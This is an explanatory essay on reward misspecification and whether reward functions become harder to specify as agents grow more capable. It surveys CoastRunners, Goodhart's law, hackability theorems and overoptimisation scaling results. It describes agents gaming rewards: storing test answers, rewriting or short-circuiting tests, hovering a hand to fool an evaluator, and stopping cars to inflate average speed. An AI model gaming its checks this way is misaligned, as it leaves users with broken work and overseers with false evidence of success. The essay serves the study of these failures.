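# The difficulty of specifying reward functions as AI agents grow more capable

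## What a reward function is, and what it means for one to be harder to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, gets better at a task by repeatedly attempting it and receiving a score. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. The learning algorithm does not include a reward function, so somebody has to supply one.

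Training changes the agent's policy, the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. In a modern system, the policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The agent makes many attempts, and the algorithm compares their scores and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. After enough rounds, the agent mostly behaves in ways that score highly. The designer's intent affects this process only through the score, so two attempts with equal scores count as equally good, even if a person would judge them very differently.

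Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives two small cases where the reward does its job. An agent in a grid of cells gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal cell, so its total is minus its travel time, and the best total belongs to the fastest route. A board-game player gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so its average total is its probability of winning. In general, if an attempt $\tau$ yields rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, its total, called the return, is

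$$G(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$$

and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. (Many systems also discount rewards that arrive later.) Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, quote for their students, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising a sum of this kind. Even if that is true, it says only that a suitable reward exists. Finding it is another matter.

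A small change to the reward in the grid example shows why. Suppose the agent gets +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, to encourage it to get there. The return is now the number of steps the agent takes towards the goal. Because the episode ends when the agent arrives, the best policy is to step away from the goal and back again forever, without ever reaching it.

Knox catches such errors by taking outcomes that everybody ranks the same way and checking whether the returns rank them that way too. Suppose a self-driving car earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes earns +3, while a car that never leaves its parking space earns 0. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return. Ranking single outcomes correctly is also not enough. If a successful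 trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, the order is right, but a driver that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is a higher return than staying parked, even though hardly anyone would accept a ride with that risk of a crash.

### The boat race

The standard example of a reward going wrong comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described an agent that had learned to play it. Players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the players' aim and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept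 reappearing, and it drove in circles, timing each turn to hit them as they returned. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way up the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Finishing the race was the intended objective, which is what the designers wanted, whether or not they could write it down. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that objective. The mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification. Driving in circles for points is reward hacking, which means scoring well through behaviour that fails the intended objective. Misspecification is distinct from hacking because it was in the game before any agent played it. It did little harm while the players were people, since most people know what a race is and try to finish it.

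*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), notes that a reward which exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse, for instance 1 on success and 0 otherwise. A beginner that never succeeds gets 0 every time and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), classes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward. Hitting a target is worthwhile only because it lies on the way to the finish. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes the general problem that rewards tend to mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help to get it.

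"Potential-based" shaping is a safe way to shape rewards. It adds reward when some measure of progress increases, such as distance along the course, and subtracts the same amount when the progress is lost. A boat that circles therefore has no net gain from a full loop, whereas hitting the CoastRunners targets earned reward again on every lap. Designers seldom take this precaution. Knox examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards in detail, and none of them used a recognised safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe.

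### What computes the reward for today's agents

The oldest form of reward is a few lines of code. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) prints a typical one for an agent that has to reach a place:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = -\lVert \vec{x}_t - \vec{x}_d \rVert^2$$

Here $\vec{x}_t$ is the agent's position and $\vec{x}_d$ its destination, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance. If the destination is on the far side of a maze, the agent can do well by going around the maze when the designer wanted it to go through. Code like this is easy to read, but it leaves out whatever its author forgot. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face. A better reward would have combined three conditions, any of which is easy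 to miss: the red block's bottom face is high, its top face is above its bottom face, and its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block.

For a helpful answer or a good summary nobody can write the conditions at all, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. That is the raw material of a reward model. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, and a neural network learns to give each output a number $r$ so that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

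$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either output, and a lead of 2 means about an 88 percent chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. Training then raises the agent's score under this model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original agent. Because the network learns from what people approved of, it also learns their mistakes. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which the human evaluator mistook for a grasp.

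When a program can check the result, developers often use that check (unit tests for code, an answer key for mathematics) as the reward. When work is too open-ended for tests but too important to judge by general impression, they write a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "states the sample size" or "names the main weakness of the study", and prompt a language model, called a judge model, to grade the work against it. A verifier is anything that computes the reward, whether tests, a rubric, a model or a person.

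Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat misspecification in all the modern forms of reward function as one problem. Let $r^*(x, y)$ be the true value of output $y$ for task $x$, which nobody can observe, and $\tilde r(x, y)$ the reward used in training. The reward is misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ fails to rank outputs as $r^*$ does, much as in Knox's comparison of the crash and the parked car. Each kind of verifier loses different information about $r^*$. A reward model reduces varied human judgments to one number and ends up over-rewarding features such as an authoritative tone. A judge model's blind spots carry over into the reward. Tests measure the result but not how the agent reached it.

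For example, suppose the instruction for a small coding task is "Write a function `median(values)` that returns the median of a list of numbers." The training environment (the task, its tools and its verifier) contains three tests.

```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([7]) == 7
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise. The designer also keeps one held-out test, which the agent never sees and which doesn't affect the reward. It checks that the median of 10, 2 and 8 is 8. Four submissions might get the following results.

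| What the submitted function does | Visible tests passed | Reward | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts a copy of the list and takes the middle | 3 of 3 | 1 | pass |
| Takes the middle without sorting | 1 of 3 | 0 | fail |
| Recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers | 3 of 3 | 1 | fail |
| Sorts the user's own list, then takes the middle | 3 of 3 | 1 | pass |

The unsorted version fails without cheating, and the reward function scores it as a failure. The stored answers are reward hacking. Training would reinforce them exactly as much as the correct solution, and only the held-out test exposes them. The last function returns correct medians but reorders the user's data, which may break something elsewhere in the program. Neither the tests nor the instruction covers this, because the need to preserve the order seemed too obvious to state. An agent that can edit files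 could also rewrite the tests, which Wang and colleagues list among the typical hacks of coding agents.

### The thesis in its early forms

Dewey (2014) proposed the reward engineering principle in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*. It holds that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and more autonomous, designing rewards that bring about the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. In Arbital's *Reward engineering*, Paul Christiano later used the phrase "reward engineering" more narrowly, to mean replacing an objective that is hard to optimise with proxies that machine-learning systems define. The broad sense, which covers designing, testing and revising reward functions, is the relevant one for asking who will do that work.

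Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave reasons for this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), two years after Dewey. They argued that a workable hack becomes more likely as the agent grows more complex and has more strategies open to it, just as bugs become more likely as a program grows. They expected hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, and more severe as agents acted over longer timescales. They also thought an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, which could explain why so few people had studied the problem. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) similarly argued that the potential for misspecification grows as agents become more general.

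Krakovna and colleagues make a more careful claim in their 2020 DeepMind essay. They observe that when a reward is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. They conclude that correct specification "can become more important" as algorithms improve. They also predict that the problems will probably become more challenging, but their argument about better algorithms supports only the claim about importance. Brakes matter more on a faster car, but they aren't necessarily harder to build. Dewey's principle covers both importance and difficulty, so its claim about difficulty needs separate support.

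At the time, these arguments rested on first principles and anecdotes. DeepMind's list of known cases had around 60 entries, many from games and simulators, but a list of cases can't show how often they occur. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), one of whom proposed the principle, expected very capable systems to try to manipulate or directly control their reward signals. But they added that specifying goals could also get easier, since methods then out of reach could become viable as systems became more capable. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treated this improvement as a requirement, arguing that any technique that fails to scale along with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap".

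### Five things "harder" can mean

"More difficult" covers at least five different claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the rest.

The narrowest claim is that the same reward, on the same task, fails more often when the agent is stronger. A weak model might manage to pass the three median tests by storing the answers. A stronger one with access to the file system can also edit the tests, or make the program that runs them exit early and report success. This is the claim that Amodei and colleagues' argument about complexity supports most directly. It has a formal counterpart in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which shows that, over all randomised policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

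Failures can also become more damaging as they become rarer. Suppose a coding agent hacks its tests on 50 tasks in 1,000, and each time a colleague needs ten minutes to notice and redo the work. That takes a little over eight hours in total. Its successor hacks on only one task in 1,000, but the task is a change to a company's billing system, and the repair takes 300 hours. The rate has fallen fiftyfold, but the damage has grown about thirty-six times. Reporting only the rate would make this look like progress. Russell and colleagues had this kind of damage in mind when they wrote that failures could become more expensive as systems gain power and autonomy. Trial and error is also a poor way to work on rewards when the first failure could do serious damage. It is more workable in the case Amodei and colleagues describe, where a company can detect a broken advertising algorithm in testing,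 or replace it after some lost revenue, and then try again.

Rewards also become harder to write because people give stronger agents more complex tasks, though the rewards for the old tasks may work as well as ever. Someone who used to ask for a median might ask a stronger agent to maintain the whole software library for six months, and the reward then has to account for speed, security, the patience of existing users and which old features may break. *Reward is not enough* (2022) gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. A robot with enough abilities could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of every source of mess, including utensils, pets and children, so the designer must add rules, and "The more the robot *can* do, the more it has to be constrained." Krakovna and colleagues add that when a task is too complex to consider every detail, designers are more likely to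 make assumptions without noticing. For example, the designer of a traffic system might assume that the routing software has no security holes. Russell and colleagues consider the extreme case of a reward that encodes an entire body of law, which they put far beyond existing abilities.

A reward function can be easy to write but slow to compute. Scoring a sales forecast by its distance from next year's sales takes one line of code, but the score isn't available for a year. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot. The designer would like to reward it for how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for each of thousands of training attempts. The designer instead checks whether any dirt is visible on the floor, so the robot isn't penalized for dirt under the rug. If stronger agents produce longer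 and subtler work, the gap between the check designers want and the one they have time to run may widen, even if the wording of the objective never changes.

The fifth claim is that each reward takes more skilled human labour. A programmer writes the three median tests in five minutes. A rubric for radiology reports needs a radiologist, probably for several afternoons, and someone else to check how the judge model applies it. Much of the labour in reward design goes into revision. Knox reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts in which 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means writing a candidate, training an agent on it, looking at what the agent does, changing the reward and starting over. Employment also depends on how many rewards are written, so total work can grow even as each reward becomes easier to write. If the hours per reward fall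 from ten to two while the number of rewards rises from 100 to 10,000, total work rises from 1,000 hours to 20,000.

These quantities can easily move in opposite directions. A developer that replaces human markers with a judge model spends fewer human hours per reward but may see more hacking, because a strong agent can learn what the judge overlooks. A developer that repairs its test-running software after every exploit can reduce hacking on its old tasks each year while each new task takes longer to write than the last. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, can settle whether the requirement holds without making the requirement any easier to write. Russell and colleagues note that engineers commonly find correct specifications harder to write than correct code, and that no proof can cover the specification itself, since "desirable" has no formal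 definition to check it against. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt again, which would provably satisfy the requirement.

### Stating an objective and instilling it

A separate difficulty is that a policy may learn the wrong goals even when the rule that scores its behaviour is right. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* distinguishes a policy's goals from the reward function that trained it, since the reward shapes those goals but they ultimately depend on the representations that form inside the network.

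A boat-racing agent could have a correct reward, 1 for finishing first and 0 otherwise, but train only on courses that run north. "Finish the race" and "go north fast" would then earn the same reward. Training may produce an agent that pursues either goal, and the designer finds out which on the first course that runs south. Adding training courses that run in other directions would help, but rewriting the reward would not, because it is already correct. Knox uses the term outer alignment for giving the learner the right problem, whether or not the resulting behaviour is right.

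A wrong reward can also produce good behaviour while the agent is too weak to find the hack, and this case is easier to overlook. Trial-and-error design tends to end this way because the designer stops revising the reward when the behaviour looks right. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the reward suits the learner the designer tested it with. In the experiments that Knox summarises, rewards that performed best in one learning context (a combination of algorithm, settings and tasks) could be suboptimal in another. A stronger algorithm is a new learning context, so the old agent's good behaviour is then weak evidence that the reward is sound.

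## The argument that stronger agents expose more errors in a reward

People who expect rewards to fail more often as agents improve usually have one argument in mind. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Every practical reward is a proxy for what its designers want.
2. Some behaviours score high on the proxy and low on the intended objective.
3. A stronger agent searches more behaviours, so it is more likely to find one of those.
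4. Corrections to the reward do not keep pace.

Without the premise about corrections, the argument shows only that an unchanged reward fails more often under a stronger agent. If designers could repair errors as fast as agents exposed them, a stronger agent would just be a better way to test the reward.

### A toy example

Suppose that 1 strategy in 1,000 is an exploit, which earns full marks without doing the job, and that an agent tries strategies at random. If $p$ is the share of exploits, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ tries is

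$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An agent that tries 10 strategies finds an exploit about 1 percent of the time, and one that tries 10,000 almost always does, so the designer gets little warning from testing the weaker agent. Even after 50 separate runs of the weaker agent, there is a 61 percent chance that it has found no exploit.

| Share of strategies that are exploits | Agent that tries 10 | Agent that tries 10,000 |
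|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If the designer removes 90 percent of the exploits, the stronger agent still has a 63 percent chance of finding one. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, which was the weaker agent's chance before any exploits were removed, the designer has to remove 99.9 percent of them.

This calculation leaves out honest solutions, which a stronger agent may find before it finds an exploit. Suppose 1 strategy in 100 does the job properly, and the agent stops at the first strategy that earns full marks. Honest solutions then outnumber exploits ten to one, so an agent that can try up to 10,000 strategies ends with an exploit about 9 percent of the time instead of almost always. If only 1 strategy in 100,000 is an honest solution, the agent ends with an exploit about 99 percent of the time. A stronger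 agent may also make better guesses, not just more of them. If half of its attempts are honest solutions and 1 in 1,000 is still an exploit, it ends with an exploit only about 0.2 percent of the time.

None of this helps when the exploit scores higher than honest work, as circling did in CoastRunners. An agent that keeps looking for a higher score will eventually settle on the exploit, however common the honest solutions are. The argument is therefore strongest for rewards without a ceiling and for tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, and weakest for easy tasks graded pass or fail.

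### Whether every practical reward is a proxy

Some rewards are exact, such as 1 for winning a board game when all anyone wants is a program that wins. The premise that rewards are inexact is more plausible for work an agent does on somebody's behalf. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares rewards for such work to contracts, which economists have long regarded as incomplete because the parties make mistakes, cannot enforce some terms and would spend too much effort drafting the rest.

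Designers may also use a proxy when they have the true reward, as they do when they shape a sparse one. Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) showed that a proxy can improve a language model more than the true reward does in the same amount of training, if the true reward gives all the model's current answers about the same score.

The measures that researchers use to check a proxy are often proxies too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. Judge models supplied the reward, and a larger evaluator trained on Reddit users' votes measured the stories' quality. In one run, when the evaluator rated the model highest, 94 percent of the model's stories opened with the same line. The evaluator compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise a line for appearing in hundreds of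 others.

### Whether some behaviours score high and still fail

The usual name for this premise is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and the idea to Donald Campbell in 1969 and Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The paper also uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of the law into four mechanisms.

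The mildest mechanism, regressional Goodhart, is plain noise. If the proxy equals the true value $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution, then only a share

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of any gain in the proxy is real on average. When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really about 1 point better. The result disappoints, but the true value still rises whenever the proxy does, so noise of this kind cannot make more optimisation harmful.

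The other mechanisms can be worse. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between the proxy and the true value holds over the range the designer checked but breaks down at more extreme values. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page, but not at ten pages. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the true value share a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the agent manipulates the measure. Only this last mechanism requires a capable agent by definition.

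Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*), asked when a proxy has no such failures at all. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

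$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it may rank the two as equal.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

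Even the safe proxy fails if the robot is allowed to act at random. One robot might toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and do nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, with average scores of 0.5 and 0, but the second is worth more to the owner, at 1 compared with an average of 0.5.

The general theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can reach every state and the reward depends only on the current step. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every policy close enough to it. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all randomised policies contains an open set, as do the set of nearly deterministic policies and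 the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. The result therefore still holds when we consider only agents that are already good at the proxy.

The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Picture policies as points on a map, the proxy as a hillside that rises to the north and the true reward as one that rises to the north-east. A walker who goes slightly north and a long way west climbs on the proxy's hillside and descends on the other. Someone who can move freely in every direction can always find such a step, unless the two hillsides slope the same way.

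If an agent can choose from only a few policies, there may be no change of policy that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues concluded that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the result also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Along a line, every reward that isn't constant rises in one direction, so it ranks the policies either in the same order as the true reward or in the opposite order.

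These results don't show that hacking is likely, because the definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely an agent is to come across it. It also counts behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true value, although training will hardly ever find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem also doesn't take the agent's strength into account. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and an agent trained on the proxy hacks it only if the agent earns less true reward than the base policy.

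How bad the failures get depends partly on what the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with $L$ attributes that a person cares about, only some of which the reward includes. They assume that the person's utility and the reward are both continuous and increase with each attribute they include. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot changes the world in steps that increase its reward, which eventually approaches the highest attainable value.

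If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. By the paper's main theorem, this is disastrous when, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. The condition holds exactly when, for any utility level, any incomplete reward and any omitted attribute, a sufficiently low floor for that attribute guarantees that optimisation ends at or below that level. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold.

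They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, none of the four can go below zero, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
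|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A weak optimiser that stops partway leaves people better off than a strong one that continues to the end. Because the loss grows as optimisation continues, this result supports the simple argument more firmly than Skalse and colleagues' theorem does. The result depends on the system being free to use up things the reward omits. If the robot could hold diversity and well-being constant, every gain in a suitably chosen reward would be a real gain.

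### Whether stronger agents find more of the failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic test. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a reward representing the intended objective. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

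| Environment | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. The intended objective was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Stopping can raise the average speed. In a hypothetical case with 20 cars, if 19 drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average is 28.5, which is higher than if all 20 drive at 28. But the stopped car never finishes its commute, so the average commute gets worse.

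The researchers called such jumps phase transitions. A designer who tested the reward on a series of small networks would have seen good results each time and no trend that predicted the drop. The correlation between the flawed reward and the true one was also a poor warning sign, because in most of the cases they examined it remained positive across an agent's attempts even when the agent was hacking the flawed reward.

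They tried three other measures of capability, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one. In the COVID simulation, where the agent set the level of social distancing, a higher rate of random testing gave it a clearer view of infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

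Riverraid also supplies the counterexample. One of its rewards paid the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which earned them more points for passing checkpoints, so their improvement served both measures. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it was perfectly safe.)

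The researchers chose the flaws, so the count of five failures in nine does not estimate how often real rewards fail. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced a diabetic patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and this counted as a failure because the true reward was the patient's expected cost. The experiments do show that a reward can work for small networks and fail for large ones with nothing else changed, and that the failure can happen without warning.

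Gao and colleagues studied the same question with language models and learned reward models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so in place of human judges they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they called the gold model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

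Their scale for the amount of optimisation was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning and

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Under both formulas the gold score rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. This fall is what they mean by over-optimisation.

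For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$ with a gain of 1 point. This corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls to 0.75 at $d = 3$, or about 22,000 answers, and to zero at $d = 4$. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results when they went on to 60,000.

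Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same across proxy sizes, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation pushes answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

A larger language model made much less difference. With the reward model fixed, the researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimise substantially faster, as it should have if stronger agents always found more exploits.

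Gao and colleagues' results may differ from those of Pan and colleagues because the two teams held different things fixed. Pan and colleagues trained each network on its reward and examined its final behavior, and a larger network could reach strategies that a small one couldn't. Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from their starting points. Larger language models may also behave better at the start of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer.

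Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and Raychev and colleagues have since tested four, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, each with a 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, larger policies wrote better stories by the evaluator's standard. When the judge reasoned first, the two smallest policies were still improving near the end of about 460 training steps, but the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. The largest policy also reached the highest peak. Its early decline fits the simple argument, but Raychev and colleagues measured training in steps instead of KL divergence, so the larger policy may just have moved further from its starting point with each step.

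Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies and that their formulas might break down for models that could. Their language models wrote single answers and had no tests to edit, so the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks are a more direct guide to current agents.

### Whether corrections keep pace

A designer first has to notice that something is wrong. Pan and colleagues gave several automatic detectors a trusted policy for comparison and asked them to pick out the policies that hacked the reward. On at least one of the five tasks, each detector scored under 60 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50.

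With a learned reward, the standard correction is to collect fresh judgments of what the agent now does and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If the constants stay the same and the distance adds up from round to round, splitting the training into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Ten rounds add about $2.3\,\beta d$, and a hundred add about twice that. Wang and colleagues survey research that found the same pattern of slower over-optimisation and diminishing gains. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the most robust retraining procedure pooled the judgments from all rounds and restarted the agent from its original state each time, and that larger reward models again did better.

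More feedback also buys safety slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that an agent's expected gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread in the true quality of answers and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ equals the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this bound and may do harm. Doubling the useful $K$ therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, which is pessimistic because a good reward model generalises. But the predicted dependence on $M$ closely matched the experiments, which used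 up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The bound does not show whether a stronger agent needs a larger $K$, and in Gao and colleagues' comparison the larger policy did not.

A judge can also improve by the usual standard, agreement with an evaluator, and become a worse reward. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. Training with the version that agreed with the evaluator on 79.2 percent of a fixed set of story pairs produced a better policy than training with a later version that agreed on 82.3 percent.

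A developer can limit how hard the agent optimises the reward instead of correcting it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for stopping training early, which prevented the fall in true reward in every case. The rule also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment. Stopping early therefore gives the developer a safe agent but forgoes some of the benefit of a stronger one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead repairs the reward, and proves that an agent optimising the repaired version does at least as well, by the true reward, as a reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than unhackability but more useful than an impossibility theorem.

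The case for pessimism is that too many things can go wrong for designers to check or list them all. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that the share of an agent's work that evaluation covers falls towards zero as the agent gets more tools. Five tools form 10 pairs and fifty tools form 1,225, while evaluation effort in their model grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. The proof assumes that combinations of tools keep creating new aspects of quality to check. If most combinations don't, coverage need not fall towards zero. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, similarly argue that designers can patch any one failure of a fixed reward but cannot list them all in advance.

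Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved the theorem about omitted attributes, also show when corrections can keep pace if the person replaces the reward at regular intervals. If the robot might destroy things for no benefit, the person's only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it gives up omitted attributes only in exchange for gains in its reward, the person can reward the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Any sufficiently small change that raises the reward then also raises utility. In the recommender example, the person should start by rewarding revenue and engagement quality, because both are scarce. Once all four attributes stand at 5, no pair matters more than any other, and the person should stop the robot.

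Repeated corrections give steady improvement as long as the robot stays within the safe range between corrections and the person knows each time which attributes matter most. For a given safe range, an agent that changes the world a hundred times as fast needs corrections a hundred times as often.

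## Measurements of reward hacking against capability in current agents

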